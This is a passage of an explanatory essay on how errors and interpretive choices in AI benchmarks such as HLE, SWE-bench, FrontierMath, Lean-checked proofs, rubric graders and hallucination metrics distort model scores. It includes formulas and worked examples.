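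Many faults remained. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions and had models attempt each one as a further check. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as "uncertain". Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scoring. Seven models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and about 8 to 12 points on the whole test. The gain on the whole test is roughly a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that about a quarter of all the questions needed a change that could affect scores.

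The revision did not change the ranking of the seven models on the whole test, except to break a tie. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Models suggested some of the repairs, which may have shifted a few new answers towards those that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

Some of the old answers were plainly wrong. One physics solution concerned the energy that binds an electron to the hole it leaves in a material. It confused three different energies and got a negative value for a quantity that must be positive, so any physicist who noticed the mistake would withdraw the answer.

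Another revision is less clear-cut. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model, the target, by having a second model, the draft, propose words that the target accepts or rejects. One question was how often the target should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips run the two sets of calculations slightly differently and the results don't quite match. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm's formula, and think the old answer confused theory with hardware. But an engineer checking a real system might find the old answer more useful. Either answer can be correct, depending on whether the question is about the algorithm itself or about how it runs on a chip.

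The 689 uncertain questions may still have correct answers. Experts disagreed about some, others needed a specialist whom the team didn't have, and the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, computer science and some natural sciences. Among the questions that failed the first check, fewer than 4% of those in mathematics had uncertain answers, compared with roughly two thirds to three quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities.

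Physicists can probably settle many of the physics questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty and graduate researchers, each working in their own subfield. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong reflected a wrong key, a grading error or an unclear question. After the experts corrected the keys and repaired or dropped the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

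Dropping questions can produce part of such a rise. If a model answers 47 of 100 questions correctly and experts drop 20 that it got wrong, its score rises from 47% to 59% (47/80) without anyone changing a grade. An audit that checks only answers marked wrong would also miss any marked right because the model and the key shared a mistake.

Auditors can use agreement between models to find wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, to 12 models from three companies. They found wrong keys for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. This method can't find a mistake that all the models have learned from the key.

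Answer keys contain errors even in mathematics, which leaves less room for interpretation than almost any other subject. The research group Epoch AI once estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one in 20 problems in its FrontierMath test had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The next month the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If the answer to a problem is a number and the key gives the wrong one, nobody would defend the key as a legitimate alternative, so a high error rate is no evidence for the middle claim.

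### The highest score a perfect model can get

Since even a model that is always right loses marks wherever the key is wrong, wrong keys put a ceiling on scores. If each question has one right answer and a fraction *e* of the key is wrong, the ceiling is 1 − *e*. For models in general,

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

where *a* is the share of sound questions that the model answers correctly and *m* is the share of faulty ones on which it matches the wrong key. Because *a* can't exceed 1, a model can score above 1 − *e* only by matching some wrong answers:

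*m* ≥ (score − (1 − *e*)) / *e*

If 10% of the answer key is wrong and a model scores 94%, it must have matched at least 40% of the wrong answers. On questions that ask for a number or a formula, it is unlikely to have done this by luck. The model has probably either learned the key's errors, perhaps because the test was in its training data, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

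A score at or below the ceiling doesn't rule this out. With the same key, a model could score 90% by answering every question correctly, or by getting 95% of the sound questions right and matching 45% of the key's wrong answers.

HLE's makers expect models to reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original test, and want researchers to have an alternative when that happens. In September 2026 they released a version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the test that they keep correcting with help from outside experts. They had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in score between the original and this version can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

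They have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how the company Artificial Analysis tests models, warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with the company's earlier HLE results. The earlier results came from 2,158 questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images and makes no allowance for models that can't process them.

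### Software tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and writes a fix. The fix is correct for the benchmark's purposes if the repaired program passes a set of tests that the model never sees. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Nobody compares the model's code with the original programmer's, so in principle any working fix can pass.

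Working fixes often failed the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. For a bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer had chosen that name, but it wasn't in the description, so a model that fixed the bug but used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three. The other seven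 had other kinds of problems.

If no correct fix could pass any of the 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6% on the benchmark. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was below that ceiling, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the change in training.

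The audit began with tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that let bad fixes through. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The faults included misleading descriptions and tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

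The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, well above the 70% ceiling that the formula gives if 30% of tasks are faulty. Lax tests may explain part of the gap, because the formula assumes that every fault makes correct answers fail, while lax tests let wrong answers pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and for 9.4% of all tasks the most common complaint was lax tests. Counting only the other broken tasks as faulty raises the ceiling to about 75%, which is still below 80.3%. Memorised solutions could account for the rest of the gap, but so could good guesses about requirements that the task descriptions left out.

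Reviewers also need a policy for deciding whether a task is broken. The human engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken. A programmer can sometimes fill a gap in a task description by studying how the surrounding code does similar things, and reviewers have to decide how much of this a fair task may require. Some of the 49-task difference may be because one group was stricter about this than the other, though the humans also found more lax tests.

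Correcting `get_annotation` wouldn't settle what counts as a good fix. Another coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, was developed with people who maintain public software projects, and its score reflects whether a change is good enough for them to accept. A change that fixes the bug but leaves the code hard to maintain could pass an ordinary test and fail this one. Both standards are legitimate, because someone who needs a program working by tonight may care only that the bug is fixed, while a maintainer has to work with the code for years.

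### Formal proofs

The strictest checking is in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs detailed enough for a computer to verify every step. If Lean accepts a proof, that proof establishes the formal statement, even if the argument looks strange to a mathematician. A benchmark that checks proofs with Lean needs no reference proof, so a solution can't lose marks for being unexpected.

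Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use Lean to score models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Because the problems were unsolved, the benchmark had no answer key that could contain errors. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture without human help and on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

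Bloom still had to choose the 68 problems, which he picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. The budget was also a choice, and a larger one might have raised the scores. One advantage of fixing the problems and the budget in advance is that failures are counted too. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics, that "Successes are announced and failures are not."

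Someone also has to translate each problem into Lean. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator omits "greater than 2", the formal statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could then disprove it in a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though it shows nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

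Lean's own conventions can cause subtler errors. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), it gives 0 instead of a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a translator uses natural numbers to state that *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* always add up to zero, the statement is false, because for 5 and 3 Lean gets 2 + 0 = 2. The same statement is true for integers, which include negative numbers.

Both are mistakes, and any mathematician who saw them would agree on the correction. But if a problem is vaguely worded, asking for example whether some quantity is "usually small", the translator has to decide how small and how often. Two mathematicians could choose different thresholds, and a proof of one version might not settle the other. Lean can check both proofs but can't determine which version the problem's author meant, and the author may never have decided.

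### Rubrics and model graders

Many useful tasks, such as writing a report, have no single right answer to store in a key. Benchmark makers often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and use a language model as the grader. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks about long professional documents. In Artificial Analysis' version, a model grades one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the answer and the criterion, but not the document, so it is unlikely to catch a false statement about the document that no criterion covers.

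The score also depends on how the criteria are combined. Artificial Analysis uses the share of attempts that meet every criterion as its main score for this benchmark, and also reports the average share of criteria met. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. With 13 criteria per task, about the average here, it will meet all of them on 0.95¹³, or 51%, of attempts. A client who can't use a report with any errors needs the main score, while an editor who expects to correct a draft may learn more from the average share of criteria met.

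Graders differ too, even when there is an answer key. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare answers on HLE with the key, and notes that another grader could decide borderline cases differently, for example over how precise a number has to be. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis uses graders from three companies to limit the advantage a company's models get if its grader favours them. It always assigns a given criterion to the same grader. This makes comparisons between models more consistent, but if that grader is too harsh, it will be too harsh on every model.

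Teams usually validate a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people. This is unreliable when more than one rating is defensible. Suppose a criterion for medical advice is that it "recommends seeing a doctor", and an answer ends, "A pharmacist or doctor can tell you more." One careful reader might accept this as a recommendation and another might not. If the team makes each person choose one rating and keeps the majority's, a grader that gives the other rating counts as wrong. Guerdan and co-authors (2025) propose letting people mark every rating they consider reasonable, so that a team can distinguish a grader that makes mistakes from one that chooses a different reasonable rating.

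This is a fairer test of the grader, but the benchmark score still depends on how strict the grader is. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 clearly meet a criterion, 20 clearly don't, and 30 could go either way. A lenient grader passes 80 and a strict one passes 50, and both are reasonable. The team can tighten the criterion, for example by requiring advice to see a doctor within a week, or report a pass rate between 50% and 80%.

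### What counts as a hallucination

A model hallucinates, in the usual loose sense, when it states something false as though it were true. To measure this, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models factual questions and told them that it was better to give no answer than a wrong one. Their hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is meant to capture how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

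At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at its high reasoning setting. The rate covers only the 61% of questions that it didn't answer correctly, so about 49% of all its responses were incorrect. Both percentages describe the same responses, but a headline with the 81% figure would sound much worse.

The definition can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each model answers 100 questions:

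| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 32 |
| Declined | 2 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 40% |
| Incorrect share of all questions | 8% | 32% |

Model A has twice model B's hallucination rate but gives a quarter as many false answers. The last row shows how often a model will mislead a user. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, for instance to decide when it should search the web. It measures this only indirectly, because a wrong answer may be a firm false belief instead of a guess, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

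Counting partly correct answers as correct can make a model look both more knowledgeable and more prone to hallucinate, even though its answers are the same. One question asks for the heating value of a fuel to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partly correct. Suppose a model gives 60 correct, 10 partly correct and 15 incorrect answers, and declines 15 questions. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions not marked correct, which is 15/40, or 37.5%. If a more lenient grader accepts the 10 partly correct answers, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 15/30, or 50%.

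Wrong answer keys can also make correct answers look like hallucinations. Models taking HLE state how confident they are, and its makers took high confidence with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, the corrections reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 63 to 28. Some of its confident "errors" had evidently been correct answers. On the whole test, the calibration error fell only from 45 to 36, so bad questions explain only part of the model's overconfidence.

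Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions in AA-Omniscience with a set half the size, dropping those that had become too easy and fixing some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also includes the results in its general index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Facts about the models don't determine what these weights should be, and a law firm might well want to swap them.

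### Mistakes and disputes

These benchmarks differ more in where people have to interpret something than in whether they do.

| Standard | What the scoring checks | Where interpretation enters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether an answer matches the stored one | In the wording of the question, and in deciding which answers are equivalent |
| Software tests | Whether the program behaves as required in the cases tried | In deciding what the description asks for and what a programmer should infer |
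| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | In choosing the problem and translating it |
| Rubric and grader | Whether a person or model thinks an answer meets each criterion | In choosing and weighting the criteria, and again in every rating |

Automatic scoring makes results repeatable because the last step involves no interpretation, but it can hide the interpretation that came earlier. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` gives the same unfair verdict every time. A rubric at least shows readers the criteria, so they can object to them.

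Formal proofs leave the least room for interpretation, since a translation error is usually easy to correct once someone notices it, and rubrics leave the most. Answer keys and software tests vary widely. A question about a prime number needs much less interpretation than one about a poem, and checking that a function returns the right value needs less than checking that a page is easier to use.

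The physicist with the negative energy, the translator who left out "greater than 2" and whoever labelled the tree "strawberry" would all change their minds on a second look. The person who wrote the question about speculative decoding might not, and could reasonably reply that it was about real chips. Asking either "What acceptance rate does the formula give?" or "What rate would you expect to measure?" would end that disagreement.

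Benchmark makers often drop such questions instead of rewriting them. This makes the score easier to interpret but narrows the claim it can support. Sous concludes that the physics benchmarks greatly understate models' ability to solve "well-posed physics problems", and the corrected scores are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence of how models handle problems that nobody has yet posed well. A physicist with a puzzling measurement often has to decide which effects to ignore and what exactly to calculate before there is a question with one right answer. A test that keeps only the finished questions can't measure how well a model would help with those decisions.
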